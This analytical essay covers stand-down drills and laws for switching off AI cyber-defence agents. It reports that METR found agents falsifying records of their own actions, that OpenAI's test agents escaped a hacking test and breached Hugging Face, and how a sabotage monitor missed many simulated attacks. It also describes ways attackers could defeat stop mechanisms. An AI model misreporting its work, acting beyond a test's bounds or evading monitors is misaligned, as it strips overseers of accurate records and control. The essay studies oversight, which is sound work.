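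METR's investigation also gives a reason not to accept the agents' own records as proof. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some part of what they appeared to have done, though always on a small scale. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) argues that no agent should control the only authoritative record of its actions. It compares an agent with that control to Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore trading of Barings, a British bank, and also controlled the office that recorded his trades. He concealed about £827 million in losses, which brought down the bank in 1995. For a stand-down drill, the evidence should come from the login service, the network equipment and the machines the agents were acting on.

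### Three thousand stops without a failure

How many successful drills would show that the stop is reliable? If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, the provider needs so many trials that a stop with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

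As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Thirty clean drills therefore show only that the stop fails less than about 10% of the time. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the provider needs about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,740 if one does.

At 20 minutes each, 3,000 drills take 1,000 hours, or 20 hours if they could be run in parallel on 50 copies of the network. A company that held one live drill a month would need 250 years to complete the same number.

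The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use. Repeating the same scripted stop 3,000 times on a quiet test network shows only that this stop works under those conditions. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked repeatedly before it failed on a kind of rule that nobody had tried it on. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

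Realistic trials still leave out an attacker, who can choose the conditions. For example, a stop might always work unless one login server is overloaded, which normally happens during one stop order in 1,000. There is about a 5% chance that the overload would not occur in any of 3,000 random trials, and the provider would then report a very reliable stop. Even if it occurred in a few trials, the measured failure rate would be around 0.1%, but an attacker who flooded the login server would make the stop fail every time.

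Tests of a related safeguard show how much its average detection rate can differ from its detection rate for a particular attack. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its automated monitoring for sabotage ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and 20 of them never. Its average detection rate was therefore between 23% and 47%, but an attacker who happened to choose one of the 20 would have escaped detection in all ten trials.

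So the provider also needs testers whose job is to make the stop fail by any means they can find. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in this way and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which now have fixes. This kind of search doesn't produce a failure rate. If good testers find nothing in three weeks, a less skilled attacker probably won't either, but a more skilled one might.

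### When both channels need the same login

SecODD requires two separate channels for stopping a defender. If each fails 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail together very rarely:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now add a shared fault. Both channels use the same login service, and 0.5% of the time it is down and disables both:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51%

The shared fault makes losing both channels about 51 times as likely. Adding a third channel that used the same login service would barely help, since the chance of losing all three would still be about 0.50%. Halving the chance of the shared fault would cut the chance of losing both original channels to about 0.26%.

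An operator who tests each channel separately won't discover this. Each channel will fail in about 1.5% of tests, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.02%, less than a twentieth of the true figure. It's better to list everything that both channels depend on, such as the login service, a network link, or the one manager who knows the procedure. Staff can then make each one unavailable in turn and try to stop the defender through both channels. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the attack on Hugging Face, that security controls must be independent of one another.

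The 0.5% describes ordinary outages. An intruder who knows that both channels use the login service can take it down just before the owner needs it.

### CrowdStrike's switch and OpenAI's 30 minutes

CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can use it to end a running agent, stop the agent from launching again on chosen machines and cut off its access to the corporate network. The product records each of these actions. It therefore covers several steps of the drill, though the announcement doesn't mention actions that the agent has already sent to other systems.

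At launch, the switch works at CrowdStrike's AI Gateway, a central point through which a company can route its AI traffic. A version that works on the machine where the agent runs is due "soon". CrowdStrike (2026) points out that tools that monitor only the network can't detect an agent whose model runs locally, so the first version might not reach a defender that uses its owner's copy of an open-weight model. The later version will rely on the same Falcon sensor that protects the machine, so one fault in the sensor could disable both the protection and the switch.

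Salesforce's MuleSoft has a similar product that can stop a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, so an operator could stop one faulty agent and leave the other 19 running. Another, from Trust3 AI, can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set limit, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes software that monitors the company's models during training and testing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting something concerning. If the software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the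 alert is false.

| | CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A way to stop an agent | A rule for deciding to stop one |
| What leads to a stop | An administrator decides that the agent is misbehaving | Staff can't show that an alert is false |
| If staff are unsure | The agent keeps running | Staff should pause it |
| Where it applies | Customers' own agents | OpenAI's more capable models, when they use tools |

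OpenAI's rule has the better default for its purpose, because people who are unsure tend to wait and see. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The rule also depends on people answering a page and carrying out the pause, though Axios reports that OpenAI wants to develop fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

The rule would need changes before an operator applied it to a defender. If the alert and the review each took 30 minutes, a fault could continue for an hour, and a defender that wrongly suspended one account a second would suspend 3,600. Pausing a training run delays OpenAI's work and costs it money, whereas pausing a defender can leave a network exposed. An intruder could make the defender look faulty and keep staff uncertain for half an hour, and the rule would then switch it off. An operator could instead have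 staff who are unsure immediately limit the defender to mild, reversible actions, and pause it completely only if they find that these are also doing harm.

### Knowing when to press it

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected to CrowdStrike's product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*: "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. His company sells tools for detecting and investigating attacks, so he has an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's experience supports him.

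On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Responders traced it to agents in a test of hacking skill, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required. After a related outage in early July, OpenAI resumed such tests on 7 July. It didn't begin stopping the runs until 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, though it apparently could have stopped them at any time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

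The 30-minute rule would probably have changed the decision in June if the monitoring had rated the activity serious enough. The activity was real, so staff couldn't have dismissed the alert as false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the software after studying this incident, so detecting it is a weak test of how well the software would recognise a different one.

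The UK AI Security Institute responded faster to a problem in one of its own tests. After it detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, Eurasia Review reports.

A drill doesn't test this decision if the manager orders the stop at a scheduled time, so the cloud provider should hold some drills unannounced. A tester makes one of the 20 agents suspend healthy accounts, and staff have to notice, find the right agent and stop it. If noticing takes 12 minutes, deciding 15, stopping 1 and confirming 4, the response takes 32 minutes. A switch that worked in one second would shorten it by less than a minute, so the provider would gain much more from better alerts or a clearer rule for deciding.

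In some unannounced drills, a defender with no fault should respond forcefully to a convincing attack. These drills would show how often staff stop a defender that is working correctly.

### Replicas, shadow operation and live drills

An operator can run these tests in a replica of its network, in shadow operation or on the live network. In shadow operation, the defender receives real data and records what it would do, but doesn't do it.

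| Setting | What is realistic | What is missing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | The defender's software and the testers' attacks | Real customers and the pressure on staff | Agents act outside the replica |
| Shadow operation | Traffic, alerts and working hours | Actions, so a stop leaves nothing half done | Real data leak through the defender |
| Live drill | The whole response, on part of the network | Usually, the worst conditions an attacker could create | An outage, or a real attack while the defender is off |

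Replicas are the only practical place to run thousands of trials, and testers can break things there that they would never touch on a live network. Replicas still need careful isolation. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) and other sources discuss disclosures that realistic tests at several laboratories have reached real systems. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, asks readers to keep these cases in perspective because they came from highly artificial test environments. That is a fair point about everyday use of AI, but the cases are relevant to the drill because a replica full of simulated attacks is the same kind of environment.

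Shadow operation is good for testing decisions. Staff can count how often they would have stopped the defender, and check whether they would have been right, with little risk to customers. But they learn almost nothing about the stop itself, because the defender hasn't isolated any servers and they can't see whether a stop would leave six of ten cut off.

Live drills test what the other settings leave out, including whether the night shift's passwords work. They can also be mistaken for real events. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recalls that on 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of the North American air-defence command. Staff identified the warning as false in less than six minutes, but aircraft had already left their bases.

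AI systems could repeat this mistake in a network drill. One agent summarises the simulated intrusion without saying that it's an exercise, a second puts the summary into a briefing, and a third reads the briefing and blocks a partner company. Staff might treat the three matching reports as confirmation, although all of them come from one invented event. The article recommends labels that stay attached to exercise data, and exercise credentials that expire. The operator should also tell partners about the drill beforehand, but keep the exact time to a small group, because anyone who knows it knows when the defender will be off.

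An operator can strictly ban access before the drill is passed only if the drill runs in a replica, because shadow operation needs real data and a live drill needs control over real machines. The operator would therefore have to extend access in stages, perhaps starting with a replica, then a month in shadow operation, then a live drill on one office's laptops. Tsipursky similarly holds that successful tests justify expanding permissions carefully, and that a failed test should lead to a repair before any expansion. Moving slowly does leave the network without whatever protection the agents would have added. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, thinks AI agents could make cyber defenders much more effective.

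A system that passes also needs retesting after it changes. Eurasia Review's article on losing control calls for a new assessment whenever an operator changes the model, adds a tool, expands permissions or alters how agents delegate work. If a supplier updates the model every week, the earlier 3,000 trials no longer count for the current version. Fifty replicas could repeat them in 20 hours, but no company will hold a live drill with its night shift every week, so companies have to decide which updates are large enough to require one.

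## Laws and bills on stopping AI in critical infrastructure

So far, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to hold a stand-down drill and who can switch off their AI. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Britain are working out how much of this to make compulsory, and whether a government should also have the power to switch off a company's AI. They mostly have in mind AI systems that cause an emergency, but a shutdown order aimed at somebody else can also cut off the model an AI defender runs on, and the defender may be responding to an emergency at the time.

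### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act sets some of its strictest requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so it might seem to cover the AI systems that defend cloud platforms and data centres.

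Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

For an AI defender, reaching a safe state would be harder than stopping. A defender that stopped within a second but left 40 healthy servers isolated would hardly be in a safe state. Article 15 adds that providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, but it doesn't require them.

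Article 14 of the EU AI Act won't apply to most AI defenders. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the definition of a safety component. Recitals don't create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and the European Commission has followed this one.

### Three systems in one data centre

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from an Irish law firm, lists three conditions for a system to count as high-risk infrastructure AI. The system must be a safety component, it must help run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk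 at one data centre and not at another.

The draft guidelines define a safety component narrowly, as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. A cloud provider with critical-entity status might use three AI systems: a fire-alarm controller, an intrusion detector, and a system that both defends and manages the service.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help service, gives the fire-alarm controller as an example of a high-risk system because it protects both the building and the people in it. The controller's provider can't use the Act's exceptions for minor supporting tasks.

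The intrusion detector is not high-risk. The Commission's nearest example is a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for attacks and alerts the security staff. That system is used only for cybersecurity and has no link to the systems that control the physical grid. Nothing suggests that the Commission would treat a similar detector in a data centre differently.

The third system is harder to classify. Suppose it blocks attacks and also moves customers' traffic to another data centre when one is overloaded. The exclusion doesn't cover it, because it doesn't work solely on cybersecurity. But it probably still isn't high-risk, because it would also have to protect something physical. The Commission puts network optimisation and load prediction out of scope, so each of the system's two jobs is outside the category on its own.

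One added function could change that. If the provider also let the defender shut down servers to stop an attacker from overheating them, the defender would be protecting equipment from physical damage. The draft also counts any system that controls or supervises a system with a safety function. A defender with permission to isolate any machine could cut off the fire-alarm controller, but it isn't clear whether having this power amounts to controlling the fire alarm. The Commission gives no example of a defender with mixed functions. One would be useful because commercial products keep gaining functions.

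Some of its examples are difficult to tell apart. A system that detects anomalies in data from a running electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown. A system that detects anomalies in such data for a human operator to check is not high-risk. If an operator reads a system's alert about grid stability and then makes a decision, the system could fit either description.

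The exclusion fits poorly with the category's purpose. According to the European Commission, systems in the category are high-risk because a failure could endanger lives and appreciably disrupt social and economic activities. A defensive AI system that wrongly suspended every account at a hospital's cloud provider could do both without damaging any servers.

High-risk status requires documentation and checks as well as a stop button, and the first two could delay updates while attackers are changing their methods every day. That is a reasonable argument for lighter paperwork, but not for exempting makers of cybersecurity systems from providing a safe way to stop them.

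The Commission's help page still called the guidelines a draft on 6 September 2026, after the public consultation closed on 23 June. The duties were postponed from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use on that date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A fire-alarm controller installed in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. For software that changes every week, what counts as a significant change may matter more than the 2027 date.

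### A switch for the US government

The American proposal focuses on AI models and their developers rather than on where the models are used. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems and would let the government order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

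The bill covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

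A hospital that uses an AI defender would not meet this test, because it doesn't sell the technology. A security company might meet it if it built its defender on a large model and earned enough from it. Many smaller suppliers of AI defenders would fall below the revenue limit, but the companies whose models they use probably wouldn't.

Each covered company would need the technical means to do four things:

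- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The third is the most useful for cybersecurity because it would let a company cut off an attacker while keeping a hospital connected. It applies when the company or the Secretary identifies a risk of a serious incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service.

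The power to give orders is narrower. The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order action only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means one of the following:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful shutdown
- the AI does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
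- the AI hides a capability or action from the people monitoring it
- the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

This list doesn't clearly cover an attacker who misuses an obedient model, because the model hides nothing and pursues the goal it was given. If the damage reaches $100 million, the second item might apply, since the developer didn't intend the attack. But if the attacker counts as the operator, then the operator did intend it. The bill doesn't resolve this. If an attack causes less than $100 million in damage and fewer than ten deaths, the Secretary might have no power to give an order.

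The bill's best-known supporting case is also awkward. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. But the bill excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The government could reply that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably disagree, and settling the matter could take longer than the attack did. (The text on Lieu's website bears a stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so the drafting had begun without this case.)

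### What happens after an order

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. As in a stand-down drill, the government would then have to verify compliance, for example through an inspection.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill gives these rights only to the company that receives the order, so a customer such as a hospital that lost its AI defender would have to rely on its supplier to object.

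Most suppliers would obey first, because the penalty for violating the emergency rules is up to $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue from its AI could lose a full year's worth in 25 days. The limit for other violations is $2 million a day.

Because of this pressure, an attacker who convincingly impersonated the department might get a frightened night manager to shut down thousands of defenders within minutes. The bill has no rule on how companies should verify an order, though the department could add one in the detailed regulations.

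The bill also leaves fallbacks largely to those regulations. The department must consider a graduated system, in which a company might slow a model down, disable one capability, or move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version before shutting everything off. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After considering these, it could still decide not to require backups. TechRepublic points out that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that use the models.

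In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the analyst Ray Wang supports being able to turn AI off but warns that it is difficult. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, calls a universal kill switch nearly impossible and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that companies control their own agents and defend against everyone else's.

Rebholz is right about a universal switch, but the House bill doesn't quite require one. A company can stop answering requests to a model it hosts, but it can't stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, and an attacker may well prefer such a copy. The bill requires the department to consider the availability of a model's weights when it defines which technology to cover, but no definition can remove copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

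In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests a more modest tool, credentials that expire. An agent with one-hour credentials loses access unless a person or system renews them, so stopping it doesn't depend on a command getting through. But an attacker could also disable an AI defender by blocking the renewals.

The bill is still at an early stage, and an August 2026 copy of Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as "under deliberation". According to IT Brew, a separate Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems.

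*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes the House bill more broadly than its text allows. It says the Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. The incident needn't have harmed anybody, since concealing a capability would count, but the Secretary couldn't act just because a model is dangerous.

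### Montana's duty on the user

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies to some users of AI in critical infrastructure, but it mainly limits the state government. The government may restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The Act also has a section on critical infrastructure facilities that a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls, wholly or in part. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must develop a reasonable risk management policy and consider a recognised framework when doing so, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency.

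NIST's framework recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate an AI system that doesn't perform as intended. A deployer that took this seriously would plan for stopping the system. But a duty to consider a framework is much weaker than a duty to build and test a switch, and the Act lets the deployer choose the fallback.

It is still useful that Montana puts the duty on the deployer, which knows what pump or server the AI controls and who is on duty at night. The model's developer often doesn't know either. If the House bill became law, a Montana water company could be planning for the loss of its AI under state law while its AI supplier prepared to carry out a federal order. Neither law would require the two companies to test their plans together.

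### Britain's last-resort clause

In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the clause as a power to close data centres and computer systems if AI risks causing a large-scale emergency. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent supported it, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

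The clause would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or offers. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that the use or operation of the AI had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise had created a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could involve large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

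This covers misuse by an attacker much more clearly than the American bill does. It applies regardless of whether the AI acted autonomously or anyone intended the result. It also allows action before the worst damage happens, because a reasonable likelihood is enough.

Data centre operators would have to install the necessary shutdown equipment, provide secure channels for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises would be similar to a stand-down drill that includes the government, and the secure channels would make orders harder to forge. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before resuming. These duties protect the shutdown mechanism and the public, but they don't require anyone to keep an AI system that defends a hospital running until the data centre resumes.

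In the House of Commons on 16 June 2026, supporters cited the ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that tests samples for hospitals (Hansard, 2026). The attack disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments in 2024 and cost at least £32.7 million. Supporters also pointed to new AI models that can find flaws in software, and to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which already gives the government strong emergency powers.

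The Synnovis attack is good evidence that a cyberattack can harm patients, but much weaker evidence for this clause, because switching off an AI system wouldn't have restored the laboratory's computers. Supporters also expected compliance to cost little, with a small initial investment at a handful of data centres. That may be right for installing the switch, but it leaves out the effects of using it, since every customer of a closed data centre could lose service.

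Under the clause, ministers would have to report each direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If the government itself stepped in to close premises or turn off systems, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, argued for the clause, saying "we must be able to switch off those systems if we need to". She saw it as a form of national sovereignty over the most dangerous risks from AI.

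### Why ministers said they didn't need it

The minister, Kanishka Narayan, recognised these concerns but answered that the Bill already gives the government a suitable power. The Secretary of State can direct a regulated organisation to act if a compromise of its network threatens national security, or if such a compromise looks likely. The direction could require the organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Narayan called the powers a backstop and stressed that they had to be proportionate because the organisations need stability. He also defended leaving rules for particular technologies out of the Bill.

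The government declined Sobel's proposal, new clause 12, and Sobel didn't push it to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments that the House voted on that day, all of which it rejected, and new clause 12 isn't among them. The Bill passed the Commons the same day and went to the House of Lords.

The minister's answer is only partly convincing, because the two powers would stop different people. New clause 12 targeted the place where an AI system runs, so a shutdown there could stop everyone who uses it. An order to stop using a model applies only to the organisation that receives it. If attackers were misusing a model that a hospital also used to defend itself, an order to the hospital would remove that defence without stopping the attackers. The government could instead direct the data centre hosting the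 model, if its compromise created the security risk, but Narayan didn't explain how this would work with a model in another country.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords. He proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI and data centres, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but said that Britain also had to stop relying on foreign technology. His company would gain from such a policy, but the dependence is real. In June, Ward had told the Commons that within the past week the US government had used export controls to stop anyone outside the United States from having access to two Anthropic models. A British company using one of those models to defend its systems would have had no say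 in that decision.

The government has proposed further powers of its own to address risks from suppliers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains these amendments from Baroness Lloyd, the minister taking the Bill through the Lords. They would let the Secretary of State order an organisation providing an essential service to restrict, disable or remove another company's product if its use could threaten national security. The text doesn't single out AI, but it is broad enough to include a hosted model.

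These amendments come closer to dealing with fallbacks. A direction could require steps to reduce the impact on the essential service, and would have to allow a reasonable period for any required action. The minister would normally consult both the organisation and its supplier first, but could skip this for reasons of national security. The minister could also require the organisation to keep the direction secret. A hospital under a secret direction might have to turn off its AI defender without telling a neighbouring hospital that uses the same one. As with the other proposals, whether anyone plans a replacement depends on how the minister uses the power.

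Northern Ireland could end up with a second set of rules, the EU's AI Act. According to Hansard, when an MP from there asked whether the Act would apply to local businesses, Narayan said the government was still considering this and working with the EU on a proposal.

### A national defender

Ministers were declining a special switch for AI while the government was planning to depend on AI for defence. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, has drawn up a blueprint for a national system in which AI agents would identify threats to energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, confirmed the plan and said it would build agents into "machine-speed cyber defence". The government also wants defensive AI that can find and repair software flaws at that speed.

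The plan and the proposed shutdown powers both respond to new AI models that can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. They are compatible, because a government that wants to use powerful agents has more reason to want to be able to stop them. But the government would then both own a defensive system and have the authority to order its shutdown. It would have to decide who could overrule GCHQ if the system began blocking healthy hospital networks in the middle of the night.

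A national system also means that a single fault could affect more hospitals at once. One faulty update might affect about 20 of 200 hospitals if they use ten different defenders, but it could affect all 200 if they rely on one national defender. The benefit of a national system is that a warning from an attack on one hospital could protect the other 199 within seconds. Keeping a simple local defence at each hospital would preserve most of that benefit and limit the damage from a bad update or a shutdown.

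Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that the government couldn't secure the state just by buying finished products, and the Cabinet Office has asked leading AI companies to help. Keast-Butler said that sovereignty doesn't have to mean "made in the UK" if the country manages its dependencies carefully. If the system used a model hosted by an American company, the country would have to manage the risk of Washington ordering a shutdown.

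### One order, two kinds of user

Suppose attackers are using a large hosted model to break into companies. A hospital network's AI defender uses the same model to connect alerts and decide which machines to isolate. At ten on a Friday night, a government decides to stop the model. The result for the hospital depends on which law applies:

| Law or proposal | Whom it would bind | Could it stop the model? | Fallback for the hospital |
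|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model's developer; the defender itself is outside the high-risk rules | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but through a supervisory process and not an emergency order | None required |
| US House bill | The developer, if it is large enough | Yes, if the misuse counts as a covered incident | None required by the text; regulators must consider backups |
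| Montana's Act | The hospital, if its network is a critical infrastructure facility under the AI's control | No | Whatever its risk policy provides |
| UK new clause 12 | The data centre operator | Yes, if the model runs in Britain and poses a catastrophic risk | None required |
| UK Bill and supplier amendments | The hospital, or another regulated organisation | Usually only for the organisation that receives the order | The minister could demand one |

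The EU's high-risk rules don't cover this defender because it works only on cybersecurity and because Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure doesn't include hospitals. The hospital may still need a continuity plan under the EU's general cybersecurity rules, but Article 14 wouldn't require its defender to stop safely.

In all five cases, then, the hospital could lose its defender without anyone having had to provide a specific replacement. A full shutdown might still be right. Suppose the attackers do 100 units of harm an hour with the model, 500 hospitals' defenders depend on it, and each hospital loses an expected 0.05 units for every hour without its defender. The developer could instead suspend only the accounts it recognises as the attackers'. If f is the share of the harm that comes from those accounts:

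loss from a full shutdown = 500 × 0.05 = 25 units an hour

loss from suspending known accounts = (1 − f) × 100

Suspending accounts is better than the shutdown if f, the share of the harm that the developer can trace, is above 75%. If the developer can trace 90%, suspension leaves a loss of 10 units, compared with 25 from the shutdown. If it can trace only half, the shutdown is better, even though 500 hospitals lose their defenders.

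If each hospital has a simpler defence ready that cuts its expected loss to 0.01 units an hour, the shutdown causes a loss of only 5 units. Suspension is then better only if the developer can trace more than 95% of the harm. Fallbacks at hospitals therefore also make the government's switch more usable, so a government that wanted to be able to stop a model quickly would have good reason to require the model's important users to prepare for a shutdown.

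The result also depends on whether the attackers have another model. If they could switch to one and still do 60% of the harm, a full shutdown would leave 85 units of harm, 60 from the attackers and 25 from the unprotected hospitals. Suspending accounts would then leave 100 − 40f, which is lower whenever the developer can trace more than 37.5% of the harm. A shutdown order is therefore most useful when attackers can't easily replace the model, which open-weight models make less common.

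The hospital can't know on Friday afternoon which of these situations it will face, so it needs a fallback, either simple blocking rules or a replacement model like the one Hugging Face turned to in July 2026. CISA's voluntary guidance recommends planning a return to conventional systems, which none of these laws and proposals clearly requires.

Advance notice would help the hospital, but a public warning would also give the attackers an extra hour with the model. A developer could avoid this by cutting off unknown accounts first and keeping verified hospitals connected until their fallbacks were running. The American bill would require companies to be able to suspend individual accounts, so they would have the technical means to do this. But hospitals would need to be approved before the order arrived, as with the suppliers' existing programmes for verified defenders.
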